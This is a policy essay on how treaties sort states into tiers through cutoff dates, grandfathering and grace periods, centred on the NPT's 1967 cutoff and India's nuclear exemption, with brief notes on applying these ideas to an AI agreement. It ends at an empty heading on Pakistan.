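# Cutoff dates and phased obligations in treaties, and whether they could work for an AI agreement

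## How treaties give different states different rules

A treaty can give all its parties the same duties, or it can divide them into tiers, each with its own rights and duties. A state's tier usually depends on what it possessed, produced or earned at some point in the past. Tiers work differently in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

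The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) sorts states by a cutoff date. Article IX defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. These states promise not to transfer their weapons, and all other parties promise not to acquire any. The cutoff had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other state could qualify. All parties also agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, which would eventually end the difference between the two groups, but the treaty sets no deadline.

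The Montreal Protocol sets deadlines for all parties, but *Article 5*, in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) text, lets developing countries that use little of the controlled chemicals meet the original limits ten years late. The Protocol therefore phases out the gap between the tiers on a timetable, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) freezes the gap until states negotiate an end to it.

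A cutoff date is a date that a treaty uses to sort states into categories. Grandfathering lets those who already have or do something continue, while forbidding it to everyone else. A grace period gives some parties extra time before a rule that binds all parties applies to them. Parties form a treaty club when membership, or a place in the better tier, brings rights or benefits that others lack. Economists often use "grandfathering" a little more narrowly. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) uses the word to mean handing out rights to pollute or to extract a resource in proportion to past use. The NPT's version is all or nothing, so a state with one test before 1967 has the same standing as a state with hundreds.

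The term "grandfather clause" comes from the voting laws of the American South. Around 1900 several southern states made voters pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted men who could have voted before Black men gained the franchise, along with their descendants. Louisiana's constitution of 1898, reprinted by the teaching site History Matters, exempted men entitled to vote on or before 1 January 1867, and their adult sons and grandsons, if they registered by the end of August 1898. In Texas Public Radio's *The Racial History Of The 'Grandfather Clause'*, the Harvard law professor Michael Klarman calls the exemption "politically necessary" because poor whites would otherwise have opposed the tests. Oklahoma's clause, which used 1 January 1866, never mentioned race, yet only 57 of the state's 55,684 Black residents met its standard, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American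 Constitutionalism*. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915) the Supreme Court struck that clause down because it could find no reason for the date except to evade the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting. The syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guinn & Beal v. United States* (1915) treats literacy tests in themselves as lawful. Oklahoma then passed a new law that automatically registered everyone on the rolls in 1914 and gave Black citizens twelve days in 1916 to sign up. According to Texas Public Radio, that law lasted until 1939. The etymology entry *grandfather clause* (2022) traces the phrase's use outside voting law to a 1919 article on licensing engineers.

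### Five choices for the drafter

Anyone who drafts a treaty with tiers has to settle five things. In an imaginary case, the states around an inland sea want to limit deep-water trawlers, which are emptying it of fish. One state, Arden, has an old and shrinking fleet. Another, Corva, started trawling late and is building new boats quickly.

Drafters need a way to decide which states belong in each tier. In *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, the lawyer Rajamani (2015) distinguishes objective criteria, such as emissions or income per head, from agreed lists of states. The trawler treaty could reserve licences for "any state with ten working trawlers", or it could simply name Arden. A criterion gives the other states a reason they can check, but they may disagree about how to apply it, for example whether a trawler in dry dock counts as working. Naming Arden avoids that disagreement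 but doesn't explain why Arden qualifies.

A criterion also needs a date on which it applies. Suppose Corva has six trawlers when the talks open and twelve when ministers sign. Corva qualifies if the cutoff is the signing date but not if it is the opening day, and if it can guess which date will be chosen, it will order trawlers accordingly. Louisiana used two dates, one for having the qualification and a later one for claiming it. If the date is in the past, everyone can look up who passes, so the criterion works as a list with a reason attached. The NPT's definition is an example.

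Treaties can also treat states differently through the choice of baseline, the past level of an activity from which a party's permitted level is calculated. Suppose every state must halve its catch. Arden landed 100,000 tonnes in 2010 and 60,000 in 2020, while Corva landed 10,000 and then 40,000. With 2010 as the base year, Arden may take 50,000 tonnes and Corva 5,000. With 2020, the figures are 30,000 and 20,000. The same duty to halve therefore gives Arden ten times Corva's share under the earlier base year, but only one and a half times under the later one. A later base year is a real concession to a growing country, and Rajamani counts it among the lenient terms in the climate treaties. A baseline is also an implicit form of grandfathering, because the states that did the most in the base year may continue to do the most.

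Different rules for a state can last indefinitely, end on a fixed date, or end when some condition is met. Corva might have until 2040 to come down to the common limit, or until its income per head passes a stated figure. The year 2040 is easy to plan around but may be far too early or far too late for Corva. The income figure fits Corva's situation better, but nobody can predict when Corva will reach it, and it gives Corva a stake in how its income is measured. *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, a set of slides by Rajamani (2013) for a UN climate workshop, says that special treatment rests on relevant differences between parties and should stop when those differences do. It also calls deciding which differences are relevant, and whether they have gone, a "value-laden and subjective exercise".

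Last, a drafter decides whether a state can change tiers. A party graduates when it moves from a tier with lighter duties to one with full duties. A clause could graduate Corva automatically once its fleet has stayed above twenty trawlers for three years, or it could let Corva volunteer, which might take a long time. Under the NPT, a state can move into the privileged tier of nuclear-weapon states only if the treaty is amended. Article VIII, in UNODA's text, requires a majority of all the parties to approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Any existing nuclear-weapon state in the treaty can therefore block a new one.

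### Why states write unequal terms at all

A treaty binds only those who agree to it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state "without its consent". Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, notes that a state can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, unlike a district that loses a vote in a national parliament and must still obey the law. A state that already has the dangerous capability can therefore stay outside and keep it without breaking any promise. To bring it in, the others must offer terms it prefers to staying out, and letting it keep what it has is often the offer that requires the least from them. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental cases, found that this practice removes the incentive to clean up early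 and can harm sustainability, but also that it "can be the only possible mechanism for bringing stakeholders to the table".

Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* works out what happens if the founders of an agreement insist on one deal for everybody. The deal has to satisfy the state with the highest compliance costs, so all the others receive more than they needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Suppose three states would join for payments of 1, 2 and 9. A uniform deal must pay each state 9, or 27 in all, while three tailored deals cost only 12. But tailoring takes three negotiations instead of one, so the uniform deal is cheaper overall if each negotiation costs more than 7.5. A treaty with tiers is a compromise that offers a few sets of terms through a single negotiation.

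Their model also allows the founders to save money by leaving out the states that are most expensive to include. This suits a human-rights or investment treaty better than a treaty on a dangerous capability, because the states with the most to give up are the ones that already have the capability. For example, a nuclear weapons ban that included only states without nuclear weapons would not remove any existing warheads.

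Setting different terms for different states can also help a treaty avoid the usual trade-off between more members and stricter rules. Gilligan illustrates the trade-off with eleven states, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote on a single limit, the sixth state gets its way. If only the first five join, the third does, and the limit is stricter. The trade-off arises because all members share one limit. When Gilligan lets the treaty assign each member its own level, admitting a reluctant state no longer loosens the others' duties, and the trade-off disappears for the class of problems in the model. I would not lean on this result too heavily for weapons, because Gilligan's states care about how much each of them pollutes, and the model leaves out governments that resent a rival's lighter terms. Rajamani warns that favouring some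 parties can disenchant others and so shrink the membership it was supposed to widen. Unequal terms can also weaken the rule's legitimacy, meaning the lower tier's belief that it deserves obedience.

There is also a reason to settle such terms early. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), expect negotiations to become slower and more cumbersome, and enforcement harder, as the number of actors grows. These are premises of their framework, which they set out for other scholars to test. The arithmetic, at least, supports these expectations, since five holders of a capability make ten pairs, each with its own rivalry to settle, and twenty holders make 190. Koremenos and colleagues allow that larger numbers sometimes help, because a larger group offers more ways to balance one state's loss against another's gain.

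Grandfathering also becomes harder as more states acquire the capability. Each new holder must either give it up or receive an exemption, and each exemption makes abstaining less attractive to the other states. A state willing to forgo nuclear weapons when five states have them might refuse when twenty-five do. Twenty-five seemed possible when the NPT was being made. *The NPT at 50* (Kimball, 2018) quotes President John Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. An early cutoff keeps the number of exemptions small, but it denies them to states that were close to acquiring the capability, and under Article 34 those states are as free as any other not to join.

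### Three terms from AI

A tiered AI agreement would have to answer the same five questions. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts by training the program on data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. A treaty that restricted "frontier AI" without fixing a date or a numerical threshold would therefore restrict different models every year.

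Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Compute appeals to drafters because it is a single number that a developer can calculate before anyone has tested the model's capabilities. But it measures those capabilities only indirectly.

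An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can cut off users of a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A state can therefore possess a capable model that it could not have built, and a tier test based only on who had trained such a model would miss that state.

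## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967

Article IX(3) of the NPT, which also sets the number of ratifications the treaty needed to take effect, ends with the sentence that divides the parties into two tiers. In UNODA's text, a nuclear-weapon state is one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, based on the dates of their first explosions: the United States (16 July 1945), the Soviet Union (29 August 1949), the United Kingdom (3 October 1952), France (13 February 1960) and China (16 October 1964). Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, even if they have nuclear weapons, because the treaty has no third category.

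### What the words admit and exclude

*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) splits the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state into three conditions: manufacture, explosion and the date. Shaker belonged to the Egyptian delegation during the talks, and the book records objections to earlier wordings that help explain the final one.

The word "manufactured" excludes a state that merely holds another state's weapons. The first Soviet draft, of September 1965, had divided parties into those "possessing" and those "not possessing" nuclear weapons, and Britain's delegate objected that a state could come to possess weapons simply by having custody of them. This mattered in practice because American nuclear weapons were already on the territory of several NATO allies whose forces trained to use them.

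The word "exploded" excludes a state with a finished but untested bomb. In an April 1967 paper cited by Shaker, D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that a government's decision to build or otherwise acquire a nuclear explosive would be a better criterion than a test. The decision comes earlier and is closer to what worries neighbouring states. But outsiders can rarely date it, whereas a test usually leaves fallout or a seismic record.

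The wording still leaves a loophole, because a state that had tested a device in secret before 1967 could announce the fact years later and claim nuclear-weapon status. In September 1967, one delegate in Geneva addressed this by reading the definition to cover only the five powers then "known" to have exploded a device. No state has since tested that reading.

"Other nuclear explosive device" refers to explosives for civil engineering, which some governments in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and release natural gas. Including the phrase in the definition makes it slightly easier to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, since a state whose only explosion before 1967 was for civil engineering would count. The phrase also appears in the treaty's prohibitions, which bar all other parties from making such explosives. Brazil told the Geneva committee in May 1967 that it would not waive its right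 to make them. India's delegate compared the treaty to asking Switzerland, which made no motor cars, to sign away the right to make them. Brazil proposed amendments that would have changed the definition as well as the prohibitions, but the United States and the Soviet Union rejected them, arguing that any device able to dig a canal could also serve as a bomb. India was the only other committee member that sympathised with Brazil.

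The treaty never defines "nuclear weapon". American amendments of March 1966 left a blank for a definition, which nobody filled. Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that the treaty dealt with bombs and warheads, not with the missiles or aircraft that carry them. According to Shaker, the Soviet Union did not object.

The definition depends only on what a state did before 1967, so a nuclear-weapon state keeps its status even if it scraps its last warhead. If Britain disarmed completely, Article II, which forbids other parties to make nuclear weapons, would still not apply to it. In 1967, West German diplomats raised the related question of whether a united European state could one day inherit the British and French arsenals. Washington supported the view that it could, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of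 declassified American documents with commentary.

### How the definition and the date entered the text

Governments negotiated the treaty mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, defined a "nuclear State" as one with "independent power to use nuclear weapons as of" a date left blank. The American amendments of March 1966 changed the test to "controlling nuclear weapons" and still left the date blank. They also changed the name to "nuclear-weapon State", after India had pointed out that a country with a large civilian programme and no bombs was not really "non-nuclear". The Soviet draft had neither a definition nor a date. Britain complained that without a base date a state could put off ratifying until it had built its own weapons.

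The terms "control" and "independent power" fit a dispute at the time about NATO. The United States had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet armed with American nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, and the Soviet Union feared that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The dispute held up the negotiations for almost three years, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. The United States eventually dropped the proposal. The Soviet Union accepted a ban on transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which did not mention NATO, and the two governments agreed to disagree about the American weapons already stationed in Europe. A definition based on testing probably became easier to agree on once nobody had to settle who controlled a shared fleet, though neither Shaker nor Selezneva draws that connection.

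The definition first appeared in its present form on 24 August 1967, when the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts. It was in Article VI of those drafts, moved to Article IX in the January 1968 version, and was unchanged when the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It has an odd location because the sentence before it in the August draft made the treaty's entry into force depend on ratification by "all nuclear-weapon States signatory", so the drafters had to say there which states they meant. A later revision named Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official copies. It required ratification by those three and forty other states instead, but kept the definition next to the ratification requirement.

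Washington explained the date in a note it sent to its embassies, for delivery to foreign governments, on the day of the identical drafts. The State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) calls 1 January 1967 "an appropriate date" because late in 1966 the UN General Assembly had appealed to all states to do nothing that might spread nuclear weapons or hamper a treaty. That appeal, Resolution 2149, *Renunciation by States of actions hampering the conclusion of an agreement* (1966), passed on 4 November by 110 votes to one, with one abstention. On this reasoning, any state that tested after 1966 had fair warning.

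This only weakly explains the choice of the exact day. The resolution would have supported 5 November or 1 December just as well, and 1 January looks like the nearest round date. The note was also written to persuade other governments, not to record how the two co-chairmen chose the date. Shaker gives no reason for the date, and neither does Timerbaev (1999) in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, although he was one of the Soviet diplomats who negotiated the text.

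Both governments' aims for the definition are clearer. The State Department's note describes its purpose as preventing an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. According to Timerbaev, it addressed a concern raised during the talks that a state could move into the nuclear category by building weapons after the treaty took effect. The exact day hardly mattered for that purpose, because China tested in October 1964 and the next state to do so, India, tested in May 1974. Any cutoff in the nine and a half years between would have picked out the same five states. The negotiators could not know this in 1967, but their date was already almost eight months past when they published it, so they could at least be confident about who had qualified.

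The treaty could have had more than two tiers. In 1966 Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, distinguished four kinds of state: the superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, states that could build them, and states that plainly could not. She doubted whether a single treaty could fit them all. The final text puts China, which had conducted a handful of tests, in the same tier as the United States, and Sweden, which had the industry to build a bomb, in the same tier as countries without a reactor.

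### What each tier owes and receives

The first six articles contain the exchange between the tiers.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear explosives to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | Must not receive or make nuclear explosives, or seek help in making them |
| III | Have no duty to accept inspection | Must accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities |
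| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and must help to share the technology | The same |
| V | Must help to make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available cheaply | May obtain those benefits |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |

Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, but the ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. The United States can therefore keep helping Britain design warheads. Shaker notes that a country that first tests after the cutoff cannot qualify for such help under the US Atomic Energy Act, because it is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

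The draft of August 1967 left Article III, on inspection, blank. Six Western European countries already inspected one another through Euratom, their joint atomic energy body, and wanted to keep that system. Moscow suspected they wanted to avoid inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In January 1968 the co-chairmen settled on a text that lets states make their agreements with the agency "either individually or together with other States". All parties promise not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspection covers the material. However, inspection within a country's own borders is compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states, which Japanese officials complained about in 1968.

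Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up less than the table may suggest. Article II forbids them to make a bomb, but not to acquire most of the skills and materials for one. In a May 1968 State Department paper, since published by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned that a party could legally stockpile the materials and experiment with conventional explosives until it reached "nuclear pregnancy". It could then withdraw and quickly assemble a weapon. Article X lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

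The upper tier's offer in return included peaceful nuclear explosions under Article V, which turned out to be worth nothing. According to Timerbaev, no government ever officially asked for one, because of the radioactive contamination and because nobody found a convincing use for one. The remaining offers were civilian nuclear technology under Article IV and the promise of disarmament talks under Article VI.

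### How the non-nuclear states won Article VI

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union planned to put a duty to disarm in the body of the treaty. Their 1965 drafts expressed hopes for disarmament only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims and imposes no duties of its own. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, asked for a separate article on disarmament in March 1966. That August the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, including India, Mexico and Sweden, said in a joint memorandum that concrete steps towards ending the arms race should form part of the treaty or accompany it. The identical drafts that the two superpowers submitted in August 1967 still kept disarmament in the preamble. The State Department told foreign governments that the eight had themselves suggested a declaration of intention.

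Mexico proposed a text for the missing article on 19 September 1967. It would have obliged each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate in good faith, and with all speed, towards agreements on specific measures. These included destroying existing nuclear stockpiles and the means of delivering them, and concluding a treaty on general disarmament. Brazil, India, Romania and other governments also offered versions, and the co-chairmen could no longer respond by pointing only to the preamble.

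On 18 January 1968 the co-chairmen proposed an article modelled on Mexico's, with two changes. They removed the list of measures, arguing that a debate over specifics could prevent agreement on the treaty. They also replaced "each nuclear-weapon state" with each of the parties, so the duty to negotiate now applies to states without nuclear weapons, such as Fiji, as well as to Russia. Sweden asked for two additions in February, and the co-chairmen accepted both in substance. Article VI therefore calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" and refers to "nuclear disarmament", where the January draft had only "disarmament". Sweden also obtained a line in the preamble about ending all nuclear tests.

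Attempts to make Article VI more precise failed. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to take concrete measures within five years, but the Soviet Union rejected this at a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968. In May, while the UN General Assembly was considering the treaty, Mexico sought negotiations on halting the "manufacture and perfection" of nuclear weapons. American officials replied that verifying such a halt would mean "standing guard over every weapon". Mexico won changes to the articles on peaceful uses and peaceful explosions, but not to Article VI. On 31 May the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov privately asked whether the Americans would accept wording about limiting the development of nuclear weapons and eliminating stockpiles. The Americans objected, and according to Timerbaev, Moscow dropped the matter to avoid delaying the treaty.

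The non-nuclear states won as much as they did because the superpowers needed their signatures. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is of little use if only states that already have them sign it, and the US government worried until the spring of 1968 that the General Assembly might not endorse the text. The Assembly endorsed it on 12 June, by 95 votes to four with 21 abstentions. But the superpowers also controlled the drafting, and the non-nuclear states had not agreed on the minimum concessions they would require before signing. They obtained an obligation to negotiate on disarmament, with no timetable and no agreed first step. In an advisory opinion of July 1996, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must bring these negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them.

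### What locks the division in

The veto in Article VIII makes it nearly impossible to amend Article IX(3) so that another state counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty has 190 parties, or 191 with North Korea, whose withdrawal is disputed. At least 64 of them would have to request a conference, at least 96 would have to approve the new definition, and a majority would then have to ratify it before it took effect. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states could block the change by voting against it or by refusing to ratify it.

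Non-nuclear states also have this veto, but only while they sit on the IAEA's 35-member board. The five nuclear-weapon states keep theirs for as long as they remain parties to the treaty. Article IX(3) determines who the five are, so each of them can block any change to that definition.

Under the draft of August 1967, an amendment would have bound every party once it entered into force. Romania proposed in October that an amendment should bind only the parties that ratified it, and the co-chairmen agreed. This protects non-nuclear states from duties they have not accepted, but if an amendment redefined "nuclear-weapon state", some parties could treat a country as one while others did not. No amendment has passed. Timerbaev writes that the co-chairmen deliberately made the treaty difficult to amend in order to keep it strong.

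### Twenty-five years, then indefinitely

The superpowers also wanted the treaty to last forever, but they had to compromise. Italy and West Germany, which both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, objected to renouncing them permanently while the future of NATO and of disarmament was uncertain. In October 1967, Italy proposed that the treaty run for a fixed number of years and then renew automatically for each state that had not given notice to leave. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, suggested five-year periods. Switzerland argued in November that an indefinite treaty was hard to accept in a field where technology and its military consequences were changing unpredictably.

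The draft of January 1968 set an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". Letting it lapse at that point was not an option. The National Security Archive presents the 25 years as an American concession to Italy and West Germany. Timerbaev says in one place that the Italian proposals had no influence on the co-chairmen, and in another that the clause was an uneasy compromise with the non-nuclear states. The second description fits the earlier drafts better, since both superpowers had until then proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. The concession was still small, and Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, told Rusk in April 1968 that even 25 years was too long to give up the nuclear option when nobody knew how the region would develop.

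The extension clause gave the non-nuclear-weapon states leverage they had nowhere else in the treaty. Unlike an amendment, the decision on extension needed only a simple majority, and no state could veto it. The vote was due in 1995, 25 years after the treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, and the nuclear-weapon states had to win it.

The states that wanted the treaty to continue indefinitely succeeded on 11 May 1995, when the conference in New York extended it without a formal vote, as part of a package. Under a statement of principles and objectives, states were to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 and begin early negotiations on ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals, with elimination as the eventual goal. Another decision strengthened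 the review conferences, which examine every five years how well the treaty is working. The three depositary governments also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered a great deal to the Arab states.

In this bargain, the extension took legal effect at once and no later conference can reverse it by majority vote, while most of the promises were political commitments that depended on further negotiations. The test-ban treaty did open for signature in 1996, on schedule. Had the parties instead chosen a series of fixed periods, the non-nuclear states could have used each renewal to ask what the nuclear powers had done. Indefinite extension gave up that leverage but removed the fear that the treaty would run out, which mattered a good deal to non-nuclear states with ambitious neighbours.

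### France and China

Two of the five states that the definition favours did not help write it. France did not take its seat on the Geneva committee, and China was not a member. In a note quoted in New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*, the French embassy complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest". France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, but told the assembly that it would behave as though it had signed. French officials privately assured Soviet diplomats that they would encourage West Germany to join.

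The August 1967 text required ratification only by nuclear-weapon states that had signed, so that France and China could not hold up the treaty by staying out. The co-chairmen agreed privately that France could become a fourth depositary if it changed its mind. Until it joined, France was legally free to sell a bomb to anyone, and its own declaration was the only restraint.

China acceded in March 1992 and France in August, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. Neither lost anything by the delay. Each had tested a nuclear device in the 1960s, before the cutoff, so each joined as a nuclear-weapon state, kept its arsenal and gained a veto over amendments. Both also joined in time for the 1995 conference on extending the treaty.

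A state that first tested a nuclear device after 1966 cannot wait and join later as a nuclear-weapon state. Shaker concluded that it would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would already be in breach of Article II unless it stopped making nuclear explosives or persuaded the parties to amend the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only on those terms. All three remain outside the treaty.

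## States that acquired nuclear weapons after the cutoff

Eight states have built or inherited nuclear weapons without counting as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. Four still have them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that in January 2026 India had about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60, out of 12,187 worldwide. The other four, South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, gave theirs up and joined the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states.

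### India

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, both for peaceful use. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, adds that the Canadian agreement may have permitted a "peaceful" explosion, though the American one ruled it out.

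In response, seven exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. Its members decide by consensus on rules for nuclear exports. In 1992, at American urging, they barred most sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material. They used the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the rule covered India, which had exploded a nuclear device after the treaty's cutoff date. The cutoff now largely determined whether India could buy a reactor, even though India had never signed the NPT.

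India tested again on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. The resolution condemned the tests and demanded that both countries conduct no more. It also called on them to end their weapons programmes, stop producing material for bombs, and join the NPT "without delay and without conditions". Paragraph 11 states that under the treaty "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State".

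Resolution 1172 imposed no sanctions on India or Pakistan and set no deadline. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) summarises the debate. Bill Richardson, the American delegate, said that officially recognising the two countries as nuclear-weapon states would undermine efforts against proliferation. Russia's delegate, Sergey Lavrov, called the economic sanctions that some governments had already imposed unjustified. Costa Rica's delegate, who supported the resolution, acknowledged that the Council had not protested against earlier nuclear tests. India and Pakistan have not tested since, but neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and both have kept building warheads.

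Seven years after voting for Resolution 1172, the United States set out to reopen nuclear trade with India. According to Hibbs, George W. Bush's administration saw India as a counterweight to China. On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the outline of a deal. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection, and Bush would seek changes to American law and the NSG's rules.

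The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes the steps that followed. The Hyde Act of December 2006 let the president waive parts of the Atomic Energy Act, and the two governments settled the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and the NSG granted its exemption on 6 September. Congress then approved the cooperation agreement within a month, skipping a thirty-day wait that its own law required. The agreement took effect on 6 December 2008.

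The exemption rests on seven steps that, in the words of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), India had "voluntarily taken":

- separating its civilian facilities in phases and declaring them to the IAEA;
- completing the inspection agreement for those facilities;
- promising to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access;
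- withholding enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states that lack it;
- running an effective national system of export controls;
- adhering to the NSG's own export guidelines;
- continuing its moratorium on testing, and working towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material.

In return, NSG members may sell India nuclear equipment and fuel for civilian facilities under IAEA inspection, but they are not required to. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that Australia, a uranium exporter, intended to keep refusing, but Australia signed a supply agreement with India in 2014.

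Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) argued for three days over what would happen if India tested again. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls for trade to end automatically, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. India insisted on a "clean" exemption. The day before the decision, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated India's commitment to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on testing. The final text bases the exemption on India's commitments and provides for a meeting if any member thinks one is needed, but it contains no automatic penalty. New Zealand declared it would expect the exemption to become "null and void" after a test.

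The consensus rule makes that hard to enforce, because any one member can block the repeal of India's exemption from the nuclear trade ban, just as any one member could have blocked its approval in September 2008. American law is stricter, since it ends US nuclear trade with India after a nuclear test unless the president intervenes.

Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". India has since signed nuclear agreements with at least ten NSG suppliers, and the French company AREVA delivered 300 tonnes of uranium. But Hibbs reports that none of the twelve reactors India planned with American and French companies had materialised by late 2024. Officials in the supplier countries mainly blamed India's liability law, which exposes reactor suppliers to claims after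 an accident.

The exemption did not change India's legal category, so India still cannot join the NPT and keep its weapons. It has instead sought to join the NSG, which considers NPT membership when admitting states but does not strictly require it. France, for example, helped found the group seventeen years before it joined the treaty. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016. China refused to admit India unless the same criteria would also allow Pakistan to join, and the group has not agreed on either application. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland as further opponents. In June 2026 India was still gathering support, most recently from Slovakia, according to the India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*.

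### Two readings of the Indian exemption

Critics saw the exemption as a reward for defiance. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Other countries had renounced the bomb and opened all their nuclear material to inspection, partly in exchange for civilian technology. India got the technology while keeping its bombs and opening only some of its facilities.

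Critics also argued that imported fuel would help India's weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country mines 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its power stations need 450, leaving 50 for weapons. If the power stations switch to imported fuel, all 500 tonnes become available for weapons, even though none of the imported uranium goes into a bomb.

The peace organisation WILPF went further and said the exemption violated the NPT. That claim is hard to support from the treaty's wording, because the exemption still requires inspection of exported material, as Article III does. But the exemption did depart from a 1995 political commitment by the NPT's parties that new supply deals should require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear material.

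Defenders of the exemption started from the fact that India would not disarm. In testimony reprinted in Scoop's *Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, the Bush administration argued that inspection of India's civilian facilities showed a willingness to prevent proliferation from them. A commentator at the Council on Foreign Relations likewise judged India's legal changes a net gain for non-proliferation. India's separation plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, up from only a handful. A Pakistani commentary in The Express Tribune objected to the exclusion of the other eight, which could make plutonium for weapons.

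The additional inspections were a limited gain. India chose which reactors to open, and inspectors cannot tell from those what happens in the others. Several of its other pledges, including the moratorium on testing, restated existing policy. The exemption set no limit on India's arsenal, which is still growing. No party left the NPT between 2008 and the review conference of May 2026, so the critics' worst fear has not come true. But the exemption gave Pakistan a reason to demand the same terms.

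### Pakistan

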